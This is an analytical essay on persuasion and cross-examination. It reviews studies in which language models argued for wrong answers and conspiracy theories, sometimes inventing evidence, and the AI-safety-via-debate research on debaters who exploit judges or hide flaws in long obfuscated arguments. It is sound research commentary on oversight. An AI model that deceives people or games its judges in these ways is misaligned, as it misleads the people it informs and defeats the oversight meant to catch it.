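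In an earlier experiment, from 1979, Wells and colleagues cross-examined accurate and mistaken witnesses, asking some of them mild, open-ended questions and the rest adversarial ones. The adversarial questions included some designed to draw out contradictions and a few that assumed something false, such as that the culprit wore a jacket. The result was more encouraging, as listeners were better at telling the accurate witnesses from the mistaken ones after the adversarial questions.

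This questioning may have worked better because it tested what the witnesses remembered, whereas Lebensfeld and Smalarz's cross-examiner asked them to explain what had influenced them. If a witness agrees that there was a jacket when there was none, a juror who knows the truth can see that her memory is weak. But in a real trial the juror often doesn't know the truth, and may believe there was a jacket because both counsel and the witness have mentioned it.

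Preparing for cross-examination could also make a mistaken identification harder to challenge, because it can make the witness more confident, and jurors find confident witnesses persuasive. In a 1981 experiment by Wells and colleagues, someone playing a prosecutor told some witnesses to rehearse their answers because the defence would try to discredit them. Mistaken witnesses who received this warning became more confident than those who did not.

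### What a good question requires

According to Lebensfeld and Smalarz, cross-examination can correct for something that has distorted a witness's memory only if the witness or a police officer recognises it, remembers it and is willing to report it, and the jurors can use this information properly. In their experiment, the witnesses reported the feedback within minutes of receiving it, but the listeners still made little use of it. In a real case, the witness might have forgotten the feedback by the time of the trial.

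In 2015, Austin and Kovera reported that cross-examination could help mock jurors evaluate scientific evidence when the questions exposed a missing control group. Suppose an expert testifies that 70% of patients recovered after taking a drug. Counsel might ask how many similar patients recovered without it. If nobody checked, a juror can see without scientific training that the same 70% might have recovered anyway. But counsel has to know enough about research to ask the question, and the juror has to understand why the answer matters.

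A juror may find it hard to distinguish a question that exposes a real flaw in an expert's testimony from one that merely makes the expert look bad. In a mock rape trial, cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony on the jurors. One objection is that the questioning went beyond what courts allow, so the result may reflect the power of improper questions more than that of ordinary cross-examination. The reversal also does not show that the jurors ended up closer to the truth, since the questioning would have led them away from it if the expert was right.

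A lawyer may also know which question matters and have no reason to ask it. Saykaly notes that lawyers may use cross-examination to persuade a court that a witness is not credible rather than to find out whether she is. A lawyer who wants the jury to doubt that the car was green may know that the street lamps gave a clear white light. He can ask how far away the witness was, whether it was raining and how long she looked without mentioning the lamps, and the jurors will not hear about them unless the other side asks.

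## How far can one skilled advocate move people from the truth?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery. When the doctor couldn't persuade them, Gorgias says he did, using only his skill as a speaker. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of doctor, the assembly would choose the orator.

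Socrates gets Gorgias to accept that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only in front of a crowd, which here means people who know nothing about medicine. Among doctors, the orator would not do better. So someone who doesn't understand a subject can be more persuasive than an expert when the audience doesn't understand it either. Gorgias thinks it very convenient to hold his own against the experts without learning what they know.

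The patients did well to listen to Gorgias if his brother was right, while the assembly would have picked the wrong man. The same skill worked in both cases, so a listener can't tell from being persuaded whether he has moved towards the truth or away from it. But we have only Gorgias's word that any of this happened, and he made his living by teaching oratory.

Researchers have since tested a simpler situation, in which one persuader talks to a lay judge with no opponent. This should be easier for the persuader than the assembly, where the doctor could reply.

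### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering general knowledge, illusions and forecasts. Of the 888, 180 worked alone. The others could chat about each question with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer.

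Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and the human persuaders earned money when a quiz-taker gave the answer they had argued for. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. Quiz-takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows the percentage for those who had a partner.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
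|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as in the consultancy that Carro and colleagues ran, so the persuaders seem to have had almost no effect if we average each row. The average is 70.2% with the paid humans, the same as people scored alone, and about 69% with Claude.

The researchers compared separate groups of people, so these figures don't show how many individuals changed their minds, but they do allow us to calculate the minimum share of correct answers lost. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 15.1 percentage points lower than among people working alone. Since 70.2% of answers would otherwise have been right, Claude must have turned at least 22% of those wrong. For the paid humans, the minimum is 11%. The true shares would be higher if some people reacted against their partner and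 chose the right answer as a result, because those gains would offset some of the losses.

When Claude argued for the right answer, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points. Only 29.8% of answers would otherwise have been wrong, so by the same calculation it corrected at least 41% of those. Claude changed accuracy more in absolute terms when it argued for falsehoods, but many more answers would otherwise have been right than wrong, so it had more chances to mislead people than to correct them. Allowing for that, it seems to have been nearly twice as good at correcting people as at misleading them.

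A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, another language model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored 75.3% alone and 57.8% when the model argued for the wrong answer, a loss of at least 23% of the correct answers.

Quiz-takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to a right one did not fall reliably. Some people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, and they went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. They seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable. Someone who talks to a persuader only once, about a subject he can't check, has no chance to learn that the persuader is unreliable.

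### Does the truth have an advantage?

People in the quiz may have had no opinion about many of the questions before they began to chat, but people often do have opinions about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Each person then discussed their theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The table shows how far average belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

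| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless the researchers told it to be truthful, GPT-4o misled people about as well as it informed them. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and they thought it had given them more new information. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence.

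Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model slightly strengthened many people's belief in their theory and persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

Few of these people lost a correct belief, because they started out unsure. Average belief in the first experiment started at 55, so a typical person who heard the case for a theory went from undecided to leaning towards it. The experiments did not include people who were sure that the theory was false, and such people might have been much harder to move.

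The new beliefs were also easy to correct. After the conversation, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had been before the first conversation. The participant who had been 99% confident about the chemicals finished at 10%. But the second conversation was also one-sided, because nobody defended the theory.

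A persuader may not need a conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). People could change each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

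A false verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. For false headlines, the verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. People who did well on bat-and-ball puzzles were not reliably better than others at resisting the false verdicts.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale could explain this difference even if lies are no more persuasive, because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

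The paper mislabels one of its trivia items. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who was persuaded by that explanation had corrected a mistake. The figures here come from the headlines and don't depend on that item.

### Misleading people with true statements

An advocate who has to tell the truth is less dangerous but can still mislead. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and that case's effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its case against the theories worked nearly as well as before.

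Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as the researchers had asked. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect.

A model can do this by choosing which facts to mention. To convince someone that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes, it can truthfully point out that planes leave long white trails, that governments have paid for cloud seeding, and that officials have sometimes lied about secret experiments on the public. A reader who checks each statement will find nothing wrong, because he is misled by what was left out, as with the three doors.

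Checking whether the reasons support the conclusion helps more than checking whether they are true, but it doesn't always help. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support them. Their result for true headlines is more worrying for people who start with a correct belief. When people were given reasons to think a true headline was false, their belief in it fell just as much whether or not the reasons supported that conclusion.

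The instruction to be truthful also works only if someone gives it. In the last of the conspiracy theory experiments, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Three did so freely, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made in favour of the theories were false. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

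### Many claims, true or not

Gorgias credited his success to skill in speaking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of skilled human speakers with AI, suggests that the number of claims matters more. People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text message with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The study measured only opinions and donations, so we can't say whether anyone moved away from the truth.

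The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. Untrained people raised it by 4.7 points, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This barely helped them. The AI normally sent almost 300 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

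The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

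In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that an orator doesn't need to know the facts, only to appear more knowledgeable than the experts to an ignorant audience. A long series of confident claims can create that impression even if many of them are false. It also leaves listeners little time to examine each one, which is why Aristotle advised questioners to argue at length or quickly.

Other evidence also suggests that persuasion depends mostly on apparent facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and changed one feature at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no great difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. Only removing the AI's facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially.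 The AI was always arguing for the truth, so the study doesn't show that false claims would have worked as well.

Most of the change in opinions faded within about ten months. By then, people who had talked to the AI were 1.9 points closer to its position, down from 12.9 points straight after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

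People who talked to the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, also donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised an extra 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

False beliefs might fade in the same way, or they might last longer because people build on them. The experiments on conspiracy theories can't show which happens, because the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left.

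### Is asking more persuasive than telling?

The persuaders in these experiments mostly made statements. A questioner can't fit 37 claims into a conversation if he has to wait for an answer to each, so he loses some of their advantage. But questioning also helps him, because people feel bound by what they have conceded and may not see where the questions are leading. It is therefore hard to predict which method would change more minds.

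The closest randomised comparison comes from an earlier study of AI and political opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave language models one of eight instructions before the models talked to people in Britain. The plainest instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Models instructed to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models given the plain instruction. Models given an instruction based on deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judging and ask people about their own experiences, were less persuasive than those given the plain instruction.

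This result counts against one gentle way of asking questions, but we can't learn much from it about the elenchus, because a canvasser who asks a voter whether anyone has ever treated her unfairly isn't collecting premises to use against her, as Socrates would.

The study with the elite debaters offers weaker evidence of the same kind. In 71% of the conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own methods and may have turned to questions when they had few facts to offer.

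Researchers have also compared conversations with written messages, and the results conflict. In the study of eight instructions, talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. In *Just the Facts*, a single message worked about as well as a conversation. That message responded to the reasons each person had given for believing the theory, which may explain the difference. Length may also explain it, since people who had conversations in the study of eight instructions probably read much more than 200 words. Neither comparison shows what questions add, because an AI can hold a long conversation without asking any.

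Some evidence suggests that questions help people reason. In 2023, Danry and colleagues reported that people judged the logical validity of statements better when an AI system turned its explanation into a question instead of giving it directly. Those questions were meant to help people notice flaws, whereas a questioner arguing for a false conclusion would avoid asking about the flaw.

None of these experiments presented the same argument to some people as statements and to others as questions, and there may be no published experiment that did. The four steps about the three doors would make a good test. All the participants would start out correctly believing that switching is better, but unable to prove it. One group would read the steps as statements, a second would answer them as questions, and a third would only see the original puzzle again. A week later, someone not involved in the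 questioning would ask all of them for their answer.

It would also help to know which step changed a person's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a way to find out by having people report their beliefs at each turn of a conversation, not just before and after. The researchers analysed 255 such rounds, most of them short dialogues with OpenAI's GPT-5. Reporting a belief so often might itself affect it, so the test would need some people who report theirs only at the end.

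### What the questioner learns

Another, honest reason to ask questions is that the answers can correct the person asking. Suppose a man thinks his sister should sell her car. If he told her so and listed his reasons, she would probably start defending the car. He could instead ask about the two or three steps his argument depends on, such as how often she drives and what taxis would cost for the same trips.

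If she says she takes a neighbour to hospital three times a week, he learns at once that he was missing something. He can drop the idea without embarrassment, because he only asked about it. If he was right, she may accept the conclusion more easily because she supplied the steps herself.

This works because he would rather be right than win, and because she knows things about her own life that he doesn't. But a lay judge often knows nothing about the subject that the questioner doesn't. If the man asking about the three doors himself believes that switching makes no difference, he will ask his four questions in good faith and get the answers he expected. The answers won't reveal his mistake, because neither man will think to ask about the host, and both will become more confident in a false belief.

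A patient is better placed to answer questions about her own symptoms than about how a drug works, so her doctor should expect her answers to correct him only about her symptoms, however willing he is to listen.

A questioner who only wants to win learns just as much from an unexpected answer, but he uses it to find out which premises the witness will accept before he relies on any of them. Counsel who wants a witness to say that a car was blue might begin by asking whether the street lamps gave a yellow light. If she says that they were white, he drops the lamps and asks about the rain, and then about how far away she was standing. A written argument would still have relied on the yellow lamps, and she could have rejected it for that reason.

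The two kinds of questioner may use the same words until they get an answer that doesn't suit them. The brother would then ask more about the trips to hospital and say what he had been thinking, while counsel would say "thank you" and change the subject to the rain.

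## Does an opposing advocate protect the judge?

An opposing advocate seems to protect judges who start out right. Two experiments compared AI systems arguing both sides of a question with one system arguing alone. Depending on the group, judges gave up 11% to 17% of their correct answers after hearing both sides, and 25% to 44% after hearing only one. But nobody questioned these judges the way Socrates questioned Glaucon. An opponent can also help only if she finds the flaw in an argument and the judge recognises it when she points it out.

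In the three-door puzzle, for example, an opponent would only have to mention that the host knew where the car was and had to avoid it, which the four questions left out.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Developers would train both systems to win.

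The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make everything he says fit together and fit the facts, while his opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. The judge doesn't have to find that place himself, so he can know less than either of them.

Suppose an adviser tells a weak chess player that White can force a win from some position. The adviser can show a series of moves that ends in checkmate, but the player can't tell whether Black had better replies. An opponent who wants to prove the adviser wrong will play the best replies she can find. Irving and his colleagues made this precise using the theory of computation. A judge who can make only quick checks can use one perfect adviser to solve problems whose answers are easy to verify. If he has two perfect advisers who argue against each other, he can also solve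 a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is much larger, including working out who wins many games with a limited number of moves.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested a simple program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players took turns revealing pixels, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. But neither player could show the judge a pixel that wasn't in the image, whereas an advocate who uses words can invent evidence.

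### Early experiments with stories

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people about long passages they had not read in full. A written argument for each of two answers did not help them choose the right one. Adding a round of rebuttals in a follow-up experiment didn't help either.

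Longer debates helped judges more. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

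In both studies the debaters could quote the story and the judge could see that a quotation was genuine, so an honest debater could sometimes prove her point. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with AI systems as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not reliably do better than asking the judge directly.

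A judge who has never seen a story is unlikely to hold a well-founded belief about it, so these experiments provide little evidence about how judges lose correct beliefs.

### Judges who already had an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment with 68 judges in the United States, deliberately recruited so that 34 held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of them. They judged claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either two advocates (a debate) or one (a consultancy). OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advocates, who could cite reliable and unreliable sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

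The figures given earlier for mainstream judges who went from right to wrong, 8.6% with two advocates and 22.9% with one, are percentages of all sessions, including those in which the judge started out wrong. The percentages are higher when only sessions in which the judge started out right are counted.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics. Their 507 participants, split across five set-ups, judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The 92 people who only read a debate judged the same statements before and after reading it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy.

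The table gives loss and correction rates for both studies, calculated from their published percentages.

| Judges | Lost, one advocate | Lost, two advocates | Corrected, one advocate | Corrected, two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 52 of 144 (36%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 35 of 83 (42%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 33 of 131 (25%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 44 of 90 (49%) | 38 of 82 (46%) |
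| Carro and colleagues | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

A second advocate did not make judges who were wrong noticeably more likely to change their minds, since the correction rates differ little given how few judges some of them cover. Almost all of the benefit came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it.

The figures for one advocate also combine sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer with sessions in which the consultant argued for it. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges gave up 71 of 140 correct answers (51%) when the consultant argued against them, and 14 of 135 (10%) when the consultant argued for them. In debates they gave up 43 of 283 (15%). Judges who started with the correct answer therefore kept it nearly as often after hearing both sides as after hearing only a consultant who argued for it.

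But an opponent can also keep a judge from correcting a mistake. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time when a lone consultant argued for it, but only 45% of the time after a debate. A judge with a reliable adviser would do better without the debate, but a lay judge usually can't tell which advisers are reliable.

Hearing both sides protected judges more than starting out confident did. Judges who began less than 40% confident in a correct COVID-19 answer abandoned it 12% of the time in debates and 41% in consultancies. Among those who began at least 70% confident, the figures were 13% and 27%.

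### How far to trust the comparison

Neither study had a control group, so some of the losses in the table would have happened anyway, though this should affect both kinds of session. The lack of a control group matters more for the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, because part of that rise could come from people who guessed wrong and then guessed again.

Besides the number of advocates, the two groups in that study also differed in their tasks. People in consultancies had to write questions to the consultant, while people in debates only had to read. The COVID-19 study avoids this problem because its judges could ask questions in both kinds of session. But each judge took part in several sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 sessions with different judges would.

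In both studies, any questions came from the judge, who could ask about whatever puzzled him and made no admissions that an advocate could later use against him. The experiments therefore test whether an opponent protects people from arguments they hear, not from hostile questioning. An opponent might also help against such questioning, perhaps by pointing out, before the patient says yes, that "significant" has two meanings. But once she has said yes to both questions, the opponent has to persuade her to take back one of her own answers.

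Debate could also lower accuracy among judges who know a lot. By the formula for final accuracy, with a loss rate of 15% and a correction rate of 45%, debate raises accuracy only in a group that starts below about 75%. A group that started at 90% would fall to about 81%. Well-informed judges probably lose less than 15% of their correct answers, but neither experiment included a group that started near 90%.

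Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate affects how people judge related questions. For example, some people read a debate about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s, then judged a statement about a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000. Across all topics, 58.4% of people asked about a related statement judged it correctly, compared with 57.6% of people asked about the statement they had just seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% is also too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

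### Panels of judges

Courts often use several judges or jurors, and panels seemed to help here as well. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

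Simple arithmetic can explain most of this. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The panel's predicted accuracy is higher than its members' when they are right more than half the time, and lower when they are right less than half the time. The individual members improved by about 13 percentage points. If they went from 45% to 58%, for example, the formula predicts that the panels would go from 43% to 62%, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting therefore amplifies the judges' existing lean, so if an advocate has misled most of them, the panel will be wrong more often than its members are.

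Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In another set-up, 127 people read a debate, answered the question, and then discussed it online in small groups for up to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Groups that discussed the marriage puzzle did much better, but anyone who had solved it could prove the answer to the others. Someone who thinks that a supersonic airliner once carried passengers has no comparable proof to offer, especially when the rules forbid looking it up.

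### AI systems as judges

Training an AI system can require far more judgements than people could provide, so developers would like other AI systems to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges, most of them less capable than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was just short of statistical significance.

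Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 17 of its 162 correct answers, or 10.5%, the same proportion as the human judges who read debates. It lost accuracy because it had many more correct answers to lose and corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Most of the relevant facts were probably already in these models' training data.

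Some of the smaller models seemed to respond more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Google's Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, compared with 72.3% before it read any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

The AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did better. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as the human judges, and debate beat consultancy for every AI judge tested. When told to judge as a person with the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, GPT-4o was right up to 78.5% of the time. In that study the debaters could cite outside sources, so they may have told the judge things it didn't know.

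AI judges can also talk one another out of correct answers. Carro and colleagues put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 into panels of three and instructed each copy to start from either a true or a false view of the general topic. After a debate, the panels had to agree on an answer. More than half of the judges who disagreed with the other two gave in, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges based on different models didn't have to agree, and their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when they talked. But those judges were also assigned different personalities, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

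A debater that trains against a fixed judge may learn that judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 with mixed results. In one, debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In the other, it made answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Persuasive style in a debate

An opponent's correct reply may still lose to a false argument that sounds better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the quiz, tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with debates about four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose between the two suspects.

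In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to use a rhetorical device, and left the other side's speeches alone. The four devices were:

- tying every later point back to the facts in the opening speech;
- making the same case at greater length;
- using legal or forensic jargon;
- using a fallacy, such as a false choice between two options.

Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a device, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards whichever side used a device. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

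In the unaltered debates, participants chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a device. So the devices seem to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people read unaltered debates, so this may be chance, but it makes it less certain that the devices help both speakers equally.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models read each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none changed the other way. Otherwise they rewrote it. The 8.6 points therefore shouldn't be taken as the effect of ordinary jargon or long-windedness. But training a debater to win also rewards whatever changes verdicts, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what such a debater would learn to say.

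A more basic problem is that the debates hardly helped participants identify the culprit. Even when neither side used a device, only 37 of the 72 participants chose correctly, about as many as would be expected by chance. This may be because both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. The debater accusing the innocent suspect told no outright lies, so her opponent had none to expose and could only offer a different interpretation.

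Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges favour the first speaker. However, they presented each story in only one order, so the side accusing the real culprit may have had a stronger case in the two stories where it spoke first.

People who correctly identified which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have helped them resist it. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who said they were familiar with the device were no better at resisting it.

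### Does a judge know when he is right?

If judges were right more often when they felt sure, a court or developer could rely on the confident verdicts and review the others. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that confident judges are right more often. Of all their judges who read a debate and then judged the same statement, including those who later joined a discussion among people, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

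Liu and colleagues found that their 107 most confident participants, who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time. Confident participants were also slightly more likely to choose the side that had used a rhetorical device.

The questions may explain the difference. Someone who vaguely remembers pictures of Concorde has good reason to feel sure that supersonic airliners existed, so his confidence partly reflects what he knows. But judges asked about a missing briefcase in a story they had never read could get their confidence only from the debate, and half of the altered debates had been rewritten to make the wrong side more persuasive. If this explanation is right, a judge's confidence is least useful when he depends most on the advocates.

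The COVID-19 judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, though less so after debates. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave to an answer and whether it was right (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, where they heard only one advocate, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

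### Holding a debater to one meaning

Debaters can also escape refutation by changing what they mean. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, which draws on practice debates between people. A dishonest debater would use an ambiguous word, wait to see which meaning her opponent attacked, and then claim to have meant the other.

Their solution is a form of cross-examination that only computer programs could undergo. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the claim, and the copy's answers bind the opponent. If the opponent has said that a drug has a "significant" effect, the debater can ask the copy whether this means a large effect or only one that chance would seldom produce. The copy has no access to anything said after the claim, so its answer can't depend on which meaning later turns out to be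 more convenient for the opponent.

Aristotle similarly advised questioners to hide where their questions were leading. Here the person being questioned is an expert advocate, not a lay judge, and she loses only the chance to change her story. A court cannot save copies of its witnesses, but police use the same idea when they interview two suspects separately.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

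Cross-examination can establish exactly what someone claimed, but it can't show which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could sometimes make an argument so long that her opponent couldn't find the mistake in it, even when the opponent knew there was one. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two smaller whole numbers. She splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. Her opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and finding one could take longer than anyone has.

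If only one range contains a divisor, an opponent who must pick one range to challenge has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. If she picks any other range, the debate moves to a true claim and the liar wins. In this example she could show the judge the test itself, but in other subjects she may have only an expert's well-founded sense that the conclusion is wrong.

A judge who hears an argument made of a thousand claims is in the same position as someone who has given 14 answers, each 95% likely to be true, that together contradict what he believes. Each of the thousand claims is very probably true, yet the conclusion is false. The judge can't simply side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

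Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find a false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check himself.

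In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the estimator can consider every step almost certain and still doubt the conclusion. To win, the prover now has to show that some estimate is wrong, which means sorting the true steps of her own argument from the false ones, and she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

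Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under this system without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. Their main assumption is that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn its conclusion. The argument about the thousand ranges is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. The same change would barely affect an argument that holds as long as most of a thousand independent observations are correct.

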